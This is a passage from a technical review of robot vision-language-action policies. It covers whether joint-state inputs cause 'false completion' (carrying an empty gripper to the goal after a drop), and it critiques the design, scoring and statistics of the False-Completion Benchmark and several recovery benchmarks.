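Their system, ThinkProprio, then uses the state tokens to select image patches. Let $V$ be the matrix of patch features, $G$ the matrix of state tokens and $D$ the length of each feature vector. Leaving out some rescaling, the system computes

$$Q = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VG^\top}{\sqrt D}\right)G, \qquad S = \frac{QV^\top}{\sqrt D}.$$

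Each row of $Q$ combines the state tokens most relevant to one patch. For each patch, the system then selects the patch with the highest score in the corresponding row of $S$. It repeats this with the instruction in place of state and keeps every patch selected in either round. It also adds one token that averages the whole image.

On CALVIN, ThinkProprio kept about 12 of 100 patches. Votes based on state selected 3.5 on average, mostly around the gripper and whatever it was touching, and votes based on the instruction selected 8.6, mostly on the objects and targets. The score rose to 4.52, and the time per prediction fell from 52 to 22 milliseconds compared with FLOWER, the policy ThinkProprio builds on. On a real arm, ThinkProprio succeeded in 249 of 280 trials and FLOWER in 226. The score fell to 3.40 with votes from the instruction alone and 3.12 with votes from state alone, though these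 versions also kept fewer patches.

Here, joint readings direct the network towards visual evidence. A missing bottle would show in the patches around the gripper. However, the dropped bottle would remain in detail only if a vote selected its new location on the table, and Wang and colleagues did not test dropped objects.

### Leaving state out some of the time

In *SLA*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that starts from π0.5 and learns additional 3D information from a second network. During training, they randomly left out the whole state from some samples, so the policy had to learn to act both with and without it. The policy still received state as usual when running on the robot. This state dropout has the same aim as GAP, which slows learning in the state branch, but it doesn't require an estimate of when the motion changes.

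SLA was tested on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, with success averaged over ordinary and randomly altered scenes. Success was highest, at 79.2%, when the policy trained without state a quarter of the time. It was 56.7% when the policy never trained with state and 38.1% when it always did. The 38.1% is puzzling because ordinary π0.5 also uses state and scored 58.3% on the same benchmark. Something else in SLA's training may have made its dependence on state unusually harmful.

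### Why the results differ

Whether the policy was retrained without state explains some of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues replaced π0's state with zeros, its LIBERO score fell by 3.7 points. But when Juntu Zhao and colleagues trained π0 without state, it scored 94.5%, slightly above the 93.8% for their version with state. If the masked policy had been trained with state, the zeros alone could explain its lower score.

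Whether state helps also depends on what changes between training and testing. When Juntu Zhao and colleagues moved the table, the wrist image near the pen stayed familiar but the joint readings did not, so state did harm. When Wu and colleagues moved the camera, the images changed but the joint readings stayed correct, so state helped by 22 points. Each input was most useful when the other had become unreliable.

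A policy can work without state input only if its cameras and actions make up for the missing information. In the pen task, the state-free policy averaged 21.7% success at new heights with only the overhead camera, and 98.3% when two wide-angle wrist cameras were added. With absolute actions or joint angles, success fell to zero even with the wrist cameras.

The need for precision is a less convincing explanation. Chen and colleagues' small policy lost more than 80 points on LIBERO-Object without state, largely because it could no longer grasp properly. But in Yiren Zhao's comparison, knobs and switches require the most precision, and adding state changed scores on those tasks by only -1.2 to +3.3 points.

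A dropped bottle differs from all of these tests because the joint readings that mislead the policy are familiar ones. Most of them exactly match the readings from a successful carry, whereas the readings that misled π0 on a table of a new height were unfamiliar. A state-free policy could not make this mistake from joint readings, but it could still make it from images in which the arm looks the same as usual. The published results don't separate this mistake from other failures. Juntu Zhao and colleagues counted a trial as failed if any action failed or if the robot did nothing reasonable for 30 seconds, so an arm that closed its gripper above the pen and carried nothing to the holder counts the same as one that froze.

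## The False-Completion Benchmark: design, scores and limits

Li and colleagues' False-Completion Benchmark Suite changes the scene in eight simulated LIBERO tasks but keeps the instructions the same. In five tasks the gripper drops the object after grasping it, in two the target trades places with a look-alike, and in one both the object and its destination move.

### The eight tasks

| Change | Object to pick up | Destination |
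|---|---|---|
| Drop | Butter | Basket |
| Drop | Cream cheese | Basket |
| Drop | Salad dressing | Basket |
| Drop | Orange juice | Basket |
| Drop | Black bowl in the cabinet's top drawer | Plate |
| Swap | Butter, now where the cream cheese was | Basket |
| Swap | Cream cheese, now where the butter was | Basket |
| Relayout | Black bowl next to the plate, both moved | Plate |

The basket tasks come from LIBERO-Object and the bowl tasks from LIBERO-Spatial. Four of the dropped objects land in the open on the table. The bowl falls inside the cabinet, where the cameras have a limited view. The empty plate still shows that the task is unfinished, but a policy that responds to the loss could fail because it can't find the bowl.

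In the relayout task, the instruction identifies the bowl by its position next to the plate, so anyone rebuilding the scene has to keep the two together. Li and colleagues do not specify how far the bowl and plate move, so two groups could build tasks of very different difficulty from the same description. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved objects by increasing amounts and found that OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success beyond 0.2 of the paper's distance units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

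The swap tasks have a more basic ambiguity. In one passage, the cheese and butter change places "after an initial movement phase", but elsewhere in the paper they are already swapped when the episode starts. If they are swapped before the start, the policy only has to find the butter in an unusual place, whereas a later swap means it has to redirect an arm that is already moving towards the wrong object. The earlier swap seems more likely, because Li and colleagues justify keeping the original time limit by saying that only the initial scene changes.

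### How the simulator causes a drop

Once the gripper has been closing continuously for a fixed time, the simulator overrides the policy and opens it. If $g_s$ is the gripper's status at step $s$, the drop happens at

$$t_{\text{drop}} = \min\{\,t : g_s = \text{closing for each of the last } k \text{ steps } s\,\}.$$

Li and colleagues do not give $k$ or say how long the gripper stays open. If the override lasts only a step or two while the policy is still commanding "close", the fingers might catch the object again. The rule must also fire only once per episode, or no policy could finish the task.

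This rule measures time, so by step $k$ a fast arm will have lifted the bottle higher and carried it further than a slow one. They argue that the rule gives every policy the same drop at the same time and place, but that would be true only if all policies moved alike. A policy that closes its gripper on nothing also meets the condition. The simulator then opens an empty gripper, so nothing drops, and having an open gripper near the object could even help the policy. Because a simulator tracks the position of every object, a rebuilt version could wait until the object has reached a set height in the gripper.

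Where the object lands also affects what a recovery means. If it falls back almost where it started, the policy can retrieve it by repeating its first reach, without using the new images to locate it. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues tested how accurate such a blind reach has to be. They ran a scripted controller on two LIBERO-Object tasks with a fixed grasping point and no camera images, then shifted that point. The controller succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with no shift, 14 with a shift of 1 cm, 9 with 2 cm and none with 4 cm. So dropping the butter straight down may test little more than whether the policy tries again, while a bottle that rolls 10 cm away requires the policy to find it. A useful report of drop results would include the landing positions.

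### Time limit and success rule

Drop episodes get 30 to 50 more steps than the original tasks, depending on the object, to leave time for a second grasp. The extra time to notice the loss, return and grasp again is at most the length of one of π0's 50-action chunks. A policy that usually finishes early also has steps left over from the original limit, but a slow one may go back for the object and still run out of time. Swap and relayout episodes keep their original limits.

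An episode succeeds only if the policy achieves the instructed goal within the limit. Stopping early or placing the wrong object is a failure "even if the policy internally declares success", so scoring depends only on the goal $G$, not on the declaration $d$.

### Baseline scores

Li and colleagues report average success over the eight tasks. The table compares these averages with the ordinary LIBERO averages that Kim and colleagues list. UniVLA is a VLA built around learned codes for actions.

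| Policy | False-Completion suite | Ordinary LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10% | 76.5% |
| UniVLA | 18% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 19% | 97.1% |
| π0 | 36% | 94.2% |
| π0-FAST | 44% | 85.5% |

Ordinary scores poorly predict how policies rank on the suite. OpenVLA-OFT has the highest ordinary average in the table but succeeds less than half as often as π0-FAST on the suite.

On the five drop tasks alone, π0 averaged 37.6% and its successor π0.5 averaged 54.4%. So even π0 often retrieved the object and put it in the right place.

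The published averages also imply rough scores for the other families. ReViP, the policy that Li and colleagues propose as a remedy, averaged 62% overall, 65.2% on drops and 88% on relayout, which leaves about 41% for swaps. They report that it beat π0 by 15 points on swaps and π0-FAST by 40. For π0, this gives

$$\text{swaps} \approx 41 - 15 = 26\%, \qquad \text{relayout} \approx 8(36) - 5(37.6) - 2(26) = 48\%.$$

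Rounding in the overall averages could move the swap estimate by two or three points and the relayout estimate by about nine.

For π0-FAST, the same calculation gives about 1% on swaps. To reach 44% overall, it must have scored at least about 50% on drops, even if it matched ReViP on relayout. So π0-FAST did better than π0 when objects were dropped but almost never succeeded when the butter and cheese had changed places. An average over the eight tasks hides this difference. It also gives the one relayout task a lot of weight, since a policy that always succeeded there and nowhere else would score 12.5%, more than OpenVLA scored.

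### Drops on a real arm

For the real-robot version, Li and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations per task by moving a ROKAE arm by hand. One task is again to move a cup from a plate to a box. In the other, the robot puts a toy in an open drawer and closes it.

A program detects the grasp from the gripper's width, then opens the gripper at a preset point early in the arm's movement towards the destination. The object therefore falls along the arm's path, whereas in simulation it falls after a certain number of steps.

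A second round of tests used a plain table with a bright green cloth and a different wrist camera. The results table lists successes in ten trials for the tasks tested both with and without a drop, and the separate count for closing the drawer.

| Test | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Cup into box | 4 | 2 |
| Cup into box, with drop | 1 | 1 |
| Toy into drawer | 2 | 0 |
| Toy into drawer, with drop | 2 | 1 |
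| Closing the drawer | 8 | 5 |
| Cup into box, green cloth | 5 | 3 |
| Cup into box, green cloth, with drop | 4 | 1 |

Over the three tasks, π0 succeeded in 11 of 30 trials without a drop and 7 of 30 with one. A gap of that size could easily be chance. Some decline would also be inevitable, because a drop forces the robot to grasp the object twice. Suppose π0 always went back and was exactly as competent on the second attempt. If all its ordinary failures were failed grasps, it would need two lucky grasps in a row, and would succeed in about

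$$10\,(0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.5^2) = 4.5$$

of 30 trials. If its grasps never failed and all the trouble came later, it would still succeed in 11. The observed 7 lies between the two. These success rates are therefore compatible with a policy that always notices the drop but is clumsy, and they give no support to the diagnosis of false completion. The cup experiment, which counted how often the arm went on to the box empty-handed, is far better evidence.

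The drawer results also contain better evidence. π0 put the toy in the drawer in only 2 trials but closed the drawer in 8. If these counts come from the same ten trials, π0 closed the drawer without the toy inside at least 6 times, and π0-FAST and ReViP each did so at least 5 times. ReViP placed the toy in 5 trials and closed the drawer in all 10. Li and colleagues report that the baseline policies often closed the drawer after an empty grasp. Closing the drawer is the last step of the task, so the number of times a policy closed it without the toy inside is close to a direct count of false completions, although the closing score counts them as successes.

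Ten-trial scores are also unstable. π0 succeeded 70% of the time in the state-masking experiment and 40% of the time (4 of 10 trials) in this benchmark, on what appears to be the same ordinary cup task.

### A failure can look like anything

Two policies can both score 36% over 100 episodes even if one has 64 false completions and the other has none. In its 64 failures, the first might move its empty gripper to the basket and stop, while the second searches the table for the butter until time runs out. A policy's score could even improve while it produces more false completions, for example if further training made it grasp better but also made it stop whenever it reached the basket.

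Other failures have nothing to do with the drop. The arm might miss the object on the first attempt, knock it off the table on the second, or freeze. Without a breakdown of failures by type, any of these could explain the difference between 10% and 44%. A researcher could sort the failed episodes from the recordings in an afternoon, and the final positions of the gripper and object would be enough to classify many of them automatically.

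Li and colleagues' project page has three videos of π0 failing to go back for dropped butter, orange juice and cream cheese. The videos show that the behaviour occurs in the suite, but not how often it occurs or whether OpenVLA-OFT fails in the same way.

### What the joint readings show after a forced drop

The drop tasks resemble the salad dressing example, but they are not a clean test of state against vision, because the policy's state normally includes the gripper. The simulator opens the fingers to release the object, so the next reading may show an open gripper in the middle of a carry. If the override has ended and the policy is still commanding "close", the fingers instead close further than they would around the object. Neither reading matches a successful carry, even though the arm's joints are where they should be.

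So a policy could detect the loss from state alone and go back. If it carries on, the arm's posture may be outweighing everything else, as Li and colleagues think, or the policy may be misreading an unfamiliar gripper value, as it may have done in the cup experiment. We cannot tell from success rates which of these explanations is correct.

The cleaner test suggested for the cup experiment, which uses readings recorded during a successful grasp, would be easy to run here because the simulator already supplies the state input. Running the same episodes with the true readings would show how much the gripper value helps. Liu and colleagues make a similar but more limited comparison in LIBERO-Recover, where they start each scenario with the gripper open in some trials and fully closed in others, keeping the arm's pose and the scene the same.

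### OpenVLA scores lowest without any joint readings

OpenVLA, which Wu and colleagues use as their baseline without joint readings, came last on the suite with 10%. OpenVLA-OFT, which does receive state, scored 19%. If dependence on state were the main reason for failure on the suite, a policy without state should have an advantage.

OpenVLA's low score doesn't refute state-dominant bias in π0. OpenVLA is weaker on ordinary tasks, has only one camera and may often fail before the drop occurs. OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in several ways besides state. But OpenVLA's score means that something other than joint readings can produce very low results on this benchmark, so a low score doesn't measure state-dominant bias. OpenVLA's episodes would be among the most useful to watch.

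The comparison between π0.5 and π0 has the same limitation. State enters the two networks at different places, but this may not explain the 16.8-point gap on drops, because π0.5 is also better at ordinary long tasks (92.4% against 85.2% on LIBERO-Long) and was trained differently.

A fair test would train one policy with and without state input and run both versions on the drop tasks. Yiren Zhao and colleagues had suitable policies: versions with five kinds of state input and one with none. They cite Li and colleagues' warning about false completion as part of their motivation, but they tested on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, rather than the suite.

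### Swapped and moved objects

In the swap and relayout tasks, any failure starts with the policy's own mistake. A policy told to fetch the butter might pick up the cheese instead, in which case its gripper is full and it carries the object normally. If it stops after putting the cheese in the basket, the formula counts a false completion because the goal is unmet. To succeed, the policy needed to recognise the butter or look for it in the right place, and noticing a lost object would not have helped.

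Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour without any drop. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing took the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached to where it usually stood and closed the gripper. They attribute this to memorised scenes and movements. OpenVLA, which receives no joint readings, was among the policies that failed when objects moved, so a policy can depend on an object's usual location without those readings.

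LIBERO-Object makes such memorising easy. Allada and colleagues examined the fifty starting scenes supplied with each task. The task files specify target positions spread over a 5 by 5 cm square, but in the supplied scenes the positions vary by less than 2 cm. In six of the ten tasks, the target is always at the same point, to floating-point precision. Across all ten tasks, the targets sit in one of only two places on the table.

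Their scripted controller can exploit this by looking up the average target position for each task, without using any images. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the supplied scenes, but in only 10 of 30 when they spread the target positions over the full square. It succeeded in all 30 when given the true positions, so grasping was no harder in the new scenes. Allada and colleagues do not show that trained policies use this shortcut.

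A policy that relied on the butter's usual position would go there after a swap and pick up the cheese every time. The implied score of about 1% for π0-FAST on swaps is what we would expect from such a policy, although confusion between the two small packages could also produce it. The two swap tasks and the relayout task are useful tests of whether a policy looks for its target, but they make up three eighths of a score meant to measure false completion.

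Changes to the scene can sharply lower success even when the policy doesn't misjudge completion. *LIBERO-Plus* varies factors such as layout, camera angle and lighting for ten models, and reports that success falls from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. The False-Completion Benchmark would be more informative if each swap or relayout episode were matched with one in which the scene is unfamiliar but the robot doesn't have to search for the target, for example with only the lighting changed.

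### How many episodes, and how different are they?

Li and colleagues give the number of trials for their real robot and for RoboTwin, but not for the suite. The reported scores rule out some trial counts. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* recommends 10 episodes per LIBERO task, which over five drop tasks would give averages in steps of 2 points, so π0 could not have scored 37.6%. Zhou and colleagues describe 50 episodes per task as the original LIBERO protocol, which would give steps of 0.4 points. This fits the scores for π0 (94 of 250) and π0.5 (136 of 250), but not the 68.2% for a version of ReViP built on π0.5, which would need 170.5 successes. Every score fits 100 episodes per task, but many other trial counts would also fit if each task's score was rounded to a whole percentage before averaging.

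With 50 independent episodes per task, π0-FAST's 8-point lead over π0 would have a 95% interval of about 1 to 15 points. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, one point apart, would be indistinguishable. The gap between π0.5 and π0 on drops would be clear, with an interval of roughly 8 to 25 points.

The episodes are not independent samples of the situations a robot might meet. Six of the eight tasks come from LIBERO-Object, where the target hardly moves between episodes, and the drop trigger is meant to release the object at a consistent place. A hundred episodes therefore measure how often a policy recovers from nearly the same accident, but give little evidence about whether it would recover if the bottle fell a second later and rolled the other way. The suite has only five drops for testing recovery from different accidents, however many times each one runs.

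The averages also do not account for differences between training runs, so a second π0 trained on the same demonstrations with another random seed might not score 36%. Hugging Face notes that LIBERO success rates vary by a few percent even when only the evaluation seed changes, and advises averaging over three seeds.

### Rebuilding the suite

At the end of May 2026, Li and colleagues' project page described the suite and showed videos of it, but mentioned no code or benchmark download. Without the code, another group would have to decide how long to wait before a drop, how long the override lasts, which new positions to use in the relayout task and when to make the swap.

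Even small software differences could then change the scores. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports that LIBERO scores vary with how a program seeds its random scenes and with the version of MuJoCo, the physics simulator. To reproduce published results, it runs each policy with its developers' set-up, which meant using three versions of MuJoCo. Falling objects bounce and roll, so the drop tasks are probably more sensitive to these differences than ordinary tasks are. Anyone comparing a new policy with the published 36% for π0 should first rerun π0 in the rebuilt suite.

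Other groups appear not to have adopted the suite, and those working on recovery have mostly made their own tests. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) also starts from LIBERO, but introduces the failure at a random time. It shifts the gripper sideways by 4 to 10 cm, moves the object by 1 to 6 cm or tips it over, and keeps the object visible and within reach. These accidents are far more varied than those from a fixed trigger, but none of them takes an object out of the gripper. *FoRe* (2026) replaces the fingers with a suction gripper and adds force readings, which can reveal a lost object directly. It tests recovery on 22 tasks of its own and on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, with 50 episodes for each. Because every group has used different accidents, no one can yet compare their recovery rates with the scores on the False-Completion suite.

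## Two other explanations: missing recovery examples and long action chunks

An arm may carry an empty gripper to the basket for reasons unrelated to the balance between joint readings and images. Demonstrations rarely show a robot missing an object and trying again, so the policy may never have learned what to do with an empty gripper. The robot may also be partway through a chunk of actions, and new images can't affect its movement until it finishes the chunk. *FoRe* suggests that policies continue after a failed grasp both because the joint readings resemble those of a normal carry and because few training examples show a second attempt.

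### Reopening a closed gripper

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 simulated household tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) built the winning entry on π0.5 and describe it in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*. The 10,000 demonstrations contained no failed attempts or recoveries, because the simulation went back to the start of a step whenever the human operator failed it.

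In all the tasks, the robot often closed its gripper on empty air and then got stuck, because the training data had almost no examples of a closed gripper reopening. Larchenko and colleagues added a simple rule that opens the gripper fully if it is closed at a stage where no demonstration of the task had it closed, on the assumption that the grasp has failed. They report that this roughly doubled success on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. They give no trial counts for the comparison and say they put winning ahead of rigorous ablations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

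Once the gripper is open, the policy picks the object up without guidance from the rule, so it already had the skill and lacked only the step of letting go. *Back to the Familiar Future* makes the same argument about recovery in general, that policies have the necessary skills but act unreliably from unfamiliar situations. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) found that an unchanged policy often succeeds if the arm first retraces its recent path. A small network predicts when an episode will fail and triggers the retreat. On LIBERO-Long, this method cut the failure rates of three policies by 19% to 48%.

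These results also fit the imbalance account. Opening the gripper changes the gripper reading, and retracing the path restores the earlier joint readings along with the earlier view. A policy that followed only these readings would try the grasp again in both cases.

The gripper rule would not help with a bottle that falls on the way to the basket. The gripper is normally closed at that stage of the demonstrations, so the rule would not open it.

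The entry also gives some evidence against the strictest version of the missing-examples account. Policies trained on one task showed no recovery behaviour, but the same network trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up fallen objects, although none of its data showed a recovery. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the wider range of situations helped. A policy may therefore learn to retrieve a dropped bottle from demonstrations of other objects lying in other places.

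### Restarting from real failures

LIBERO-Recover tests what policies do after failures that occur without outside interference. To collect these failures, Liu and colleagues ran six policies on 130 LIBERO tasks. A vision-language model located the moment when each failed run went wrong and sorted the failures into four levels of difficulty, and four people checked the labels. This produced 2,178 scenarios. The table shows how often policies then completed the original task, as an unweighted average of the published scores for the four task suites.

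| Level | What recovery requires | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating the failed action, with the scene almost unchanged | 48.4% | 46.8% | 40.0% | 30.4% |
| 2 | Adapting the action to an object that has moved but is still usable | 26.4% | 23.9% | 22.9% | 25.6% |
| 3 | Restoring the object first, such as a bowl knocked out of position | 14.2% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 15.3% |
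| 4 | Restoring or removing something else that is in the way | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The scores warrant some caution because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical results in seven of the sixteen combinations of suite and level. That is unlikely for two separate policies and may be a copying error. Liu and colleagues also retrained all the policies in one framework. Their π0 uses a different vision-language model from the original and predicts eight actions at a time instead of fifty.

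A missed grasp that leaves the object in place belongs to level 1. To recover, the policy only has to repeat a grasp it does well in ordinary episodes, yet even the best policy fails about half the time. Recovery at higher levels depends more on dexterity. For example, one policy trained on recoveries still approached a fallen juice carton as if it were upright.

The main metric is the recovery success rate. With $N$ attempts and $G_i = 1$ if attempt $i$ ends with the goal met,

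$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i.$$

Recovery degradation compares performance before a failure, $M_{\text{pre}}$, with performance afterwards, $M_{\text{post}}$:

$$\text{RD} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{post}} + \epsilon}{M_{\text{pre}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On LIBERO-Spatial, average success fell from 15.0% to 6.7%, which gives a degradation of about 55%. In an illustration of the idea, Liu and colleagues save the simulator state every 20 steps of a failed run and restart the policy from each one. The 15.0% is surprisingly low for moments before anything has gone wrong.

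Recovery consistency measures how much the recovery success rate $R_k$ varies from one task $k$ to another:

$$\text{RC} = 1 - \operatorname{Std}_k(R_k).$$

A policy that never recovered would get a perfect 1. The two highest scores, 0.88 and 0.87, belong to policies built on video-prediction models. These policies also had the lowest average success at level 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the effects of actions makes recovery more stable, but success rates near zero also leave less room for variation.

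None of these metrics counts false completions. Liu and colleagues describe a policy that missed a black bowl and moved its empty gripper to the plate anyway, but they don't report how often this happened. Separate scores for attempts starting with the gripper open and with it closed would have been especially useful. If policies did much worse when starting with the gripper closed, the cause could be a misleading gripper reading or a lack of training on reopening, but not a general inability to find the object.

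### Training on recoveries

If missing recovery examples are the problem, adding them should help. Liu and colleagues trained two policies on a mix of ordinary demonstrations and recorded recoveries, with recoveries supplying about 40% of the frames. Four people had recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure scenarios that were not in the test.

| Recovery success | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-100 | Average |
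|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.6% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with recovery training | 17.8% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 23.6% | 25.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 5.7% | 26.0% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 with recovery training | 11.6% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 20.6% | 21.2% |

The gains are modest. Liu and colleagues give OpenVLA-OFT's original average as 20.8%, which would make its gain look larger, but their four suite scores average 23.0%. Ordinary LIBERO success barely changed, and they conclude that recovery training does not transfer to failures in normal runs. However, OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in nearly all ordinary episodes, so it had little room to improve.

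This training also covered only about half a pass through the data, so the policies never saw many of the recovery frames. The small gains are therefore weak evidence against the missing-examples explanation.

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit in a better-controlled comparison. It trained two versions of π0 on simulated two-armed tasks with extra recordings of short task steps. For each type of error, one version received 50 ordinary recordings and the other received 50 corrections. The corrections raised average success on five tasks from 31.6% to 40.8%, and from 11.8% to 20.8% for π0-FAST. Because both versions had the same amount of extra data and the test used normal starts, the result shows that learning to correct mistakes helped in ordinary episodes here. These policies failed far more often than OpenVLA-OFT does on LIBERO, so the training had more failures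 to fix.

The choice of failures also mattered, and a policy seems to benefit more from training on errors like those it actually makes. Xiao and colleagues measured how far the gripper was from the object when real grasps failed, and generated training examples with similar errors. On a partly different set of five tasks, with a monitor running that could trigger a retry, π0 succeeded 56.6% of the time when trained with these examples and 44.4% when the errors were drawn evenly from the same range.

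But a benefit from recovery examples doesn't rule out imbalance. As in the example with two weights, demonstrations in which posture and images conflict encourage the policy to use the images, so a lack of such demonstrations may allow the imbalance to develop.

### Moving without a new image

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), the prediction horizon is the number of actions in a predicted chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before the next prediction. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that, in the policies it examined, all the actions in a chunk attend to the same image and instruction tokens. The last action in a chunk therefore depends on the same image as the first.

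In LIBERO-Recover, recovery success fell in all four suites as the chunk grew from 4 to 32 actions. At 20 actions a second, this increases the time between new images from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues plot the decline but don't give the numbers in the text. They write that they varied only the number of executed actions, but they also describe every policy as predicting just eight actions, too few for a 32-action chunk. If they retrained the policies to predict longer chunks, some of the decline may come from the difficulty of predicting further ahead.

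Executing fewer actions between images also helps in ordinary episodes. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026), a version of SmolVLA had a LIBERO success rate of 75.9% with a new image after every action, 71.0% with a new image every 25 actions and 53.9% with a new image every 50. Most of the drop came between 25 and 50 actions, the second half of the chunk.

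Chunks can also be too short. *GaussVLA* (2026) compares chunk lengths on CALVIN. The robot completed an average of 1.65 tasks in a row with chunks of 20 actions and 1.47 with chunks of 10, but did worse with chunks of 50. Executing only the start of a chunk is another danger. Yu's VREgo policy kept scheduling the block's release for step 48 but carried out only the first eight steps.

Long chunks do not explain an entire empty-handed trip well. On the UR5e, π0 receives a new image every 0.8 seconds. If the arm takes four seconds to reach the basket after the bottle falls, the policy receives about five new images on the way. The delay between images could explain the whole error only if the bottle fell just before the release. In the cup experiment, replacing the joint readings with zeros sharply reduced empty-handed trips to the box, with no reported change to the chunks, so chunk length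 cannot explain that difference.

The low scores in LIBERO-Recover support the same conclusion. Each attempt starts with the failure already in view, so the policy's first prediction can take it into account, but many attempts still fail at level 1.

A new image is necessary for recovery but often isn't enough. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot controlled by short programs that a model rewrites as the task proceeds. Of 75 pick-and-place episodes, 55 had at least one failed grasp. The robot later secured and lifted the object in 15 of those, but in the other 40 it did not recover even though the model received new observations. A version that never updates its program cannot recover at all.

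### Failures on a low-cost arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines what policies do after failures that arise on their own on a low-cost real arm. Yu and Qiu trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran 20 episodes per policy and task, 320 in all. One of their failure labels, "state mismatch", resembles false completion. It applies when a policy continues on a wrong assumption about the scene, such as moving to the destination after a failed grasp. "State" here means the state of the task, not the joint readings.

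In the packing task, where the robot puts several snacks in a box, all 59 failed episodes received the same three labels: state mismatch, unstable grasp and repeated movements. (Yu and Qiu write that each failure gets a single main label, but their counts contradict this.) The labels therefore don't distinguish one packing failure from another, and leaving out this task gives a clearer comparison.

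| Policy | Successes out of 80 | State mismatch, all failures | State mismatch, without packing | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 52 of 53 | 34 of 35 | 2 of 31 (6.5%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 38 of 54 | 20 of 36 | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 24 of 39 | 10 of 25 | 8 of 39 (20.5%) |
| π0.5 | 45 | 16 of 35 | 7 of 26 | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |

ACT and SmolVLA succeeded about equally often, but ACT received the mismatch label far more often. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. The label also covers misunderstandings of the scene, such as choosing the wrong object, so it isn't a count of empty-handed trips.

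The recovery rates are also rough. The gap between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be chance. Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as any failure during an episode, but they count only 31 opportunities for ACT, which failed in 53 episodes, so they must have left out some failures. Including those would lower the rates unless the robot recovered from many of them.

All four policies learned from the same demonstrations, so a lack of recoveries in that data cannot by itself explain why π0.5 recovered more often than SmolVLA. Earlier training on other data, network design and chunk length could all contribute. Yu and Qiu did not vary any of these separately.

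### Starting beside a missed object

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third design. Four of its recovery tasks begin just after a missed grasp, with the object still in place and the empty gripper beside it. The objects are a drink on a shelf, a bag of coffee beans, a TV remote and a used cup. A fifth task begins with the cup on its side. Mao, Cao and colleagues ran 30 variations of each task and gave partial credit for progress, so the scores are not success rates.

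Eleven policies scored between 2.7 and 23.2 out of 100. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that wrote its own control programs, scored 44.2, so the policies' low scores do not mean that recovery was impossible.

Skill at ordinary tasks did not predict recovery. Xiaomi Robotics-1 had the highest score of the eleven policies on ordinary tasks, 18.1, but scored only 5.8 on recovery. π0.5 scored 13.1 on ordinary tasks and 20.3 on recovery, although the recovery tasks can be much shorter. In the drink task, for example, the robot only has to lift the bottle and hold it for three seconds. As on the SO-101, all the policies trained on the same demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks, so those demonstrations alone cannot explain the differences in recovery scores.

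LingBot-VA receives images and the instruction but no joint readings. It scored only 5.4 on recovery, but it was also weak on ordinary tasks (5.0), as OpenVLA was on the False-Completion suite. Its recovery score therefore provides little evidence about how much joint readings matter in other policies.

These starts are also a weak test of imbalance. An arm beside the object is in roughly the right posture for a grasp, and if the gripper is open too, the joint readings and images both suggest trying again. The two inputs conflict much more once the arm is moving toward the destination.

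### Staged and natural failures as test material

Natural failures show which mistakes policies make and how often. They also include accidents a test designer might not think of, such as a bowl that ends up blocking the way to a bottle. But many things change together in a natural failure. An object that has rolled away may be harder to see, reach and grasp, so a failed recovery has several possible causes. The mix of failures also depends on the policies that produced them.

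Staged failures, such as Li and colleagues' forced drops, let a researcher repeat the same drop while changing only the joint readings or only the execution horizon. But a few fixed failures may differ from those that occur in use, and forcing the gripper open itself produces unusual readings.

LIBERO-Recover is partly staged too. Liu and colleagues start from recorded failures, but then shift the objects by up to 2 cm and reset the gripper. They also stop the arm, as Mao and colleagues do, so neither benchmark can show whether a policy detects an object slipping away while the arm is moving. The SO-101 episodes can, because they continue through the failure, but each one is different.

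Xiao and colleagues base the staged failures in their benchmark, FSR-Bench, on natural ones. They measure the errors in real failed runs, draw new errors from the same distribution and simulate the consequences. They then test every policy on the same set of failures. Even after training on 50 corrections for each type of failure, π0 recovered in only 38.8% of the easier cases and 15.8% of the harder ones, which include accidental drops. Natural failures give a better estimate of how often a robot will recover in use, but finding the cause of a particular error requires staged failures.

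### What would separate the explanations

The three accounts make different predictions about a robot that has just dropped an object.

| Change to the policy | If joint readings outweigh images | If recovery examples are missing | If chunks are too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train without joint readings, on the same demonstrations | More returns to the object | Little change | Little change |
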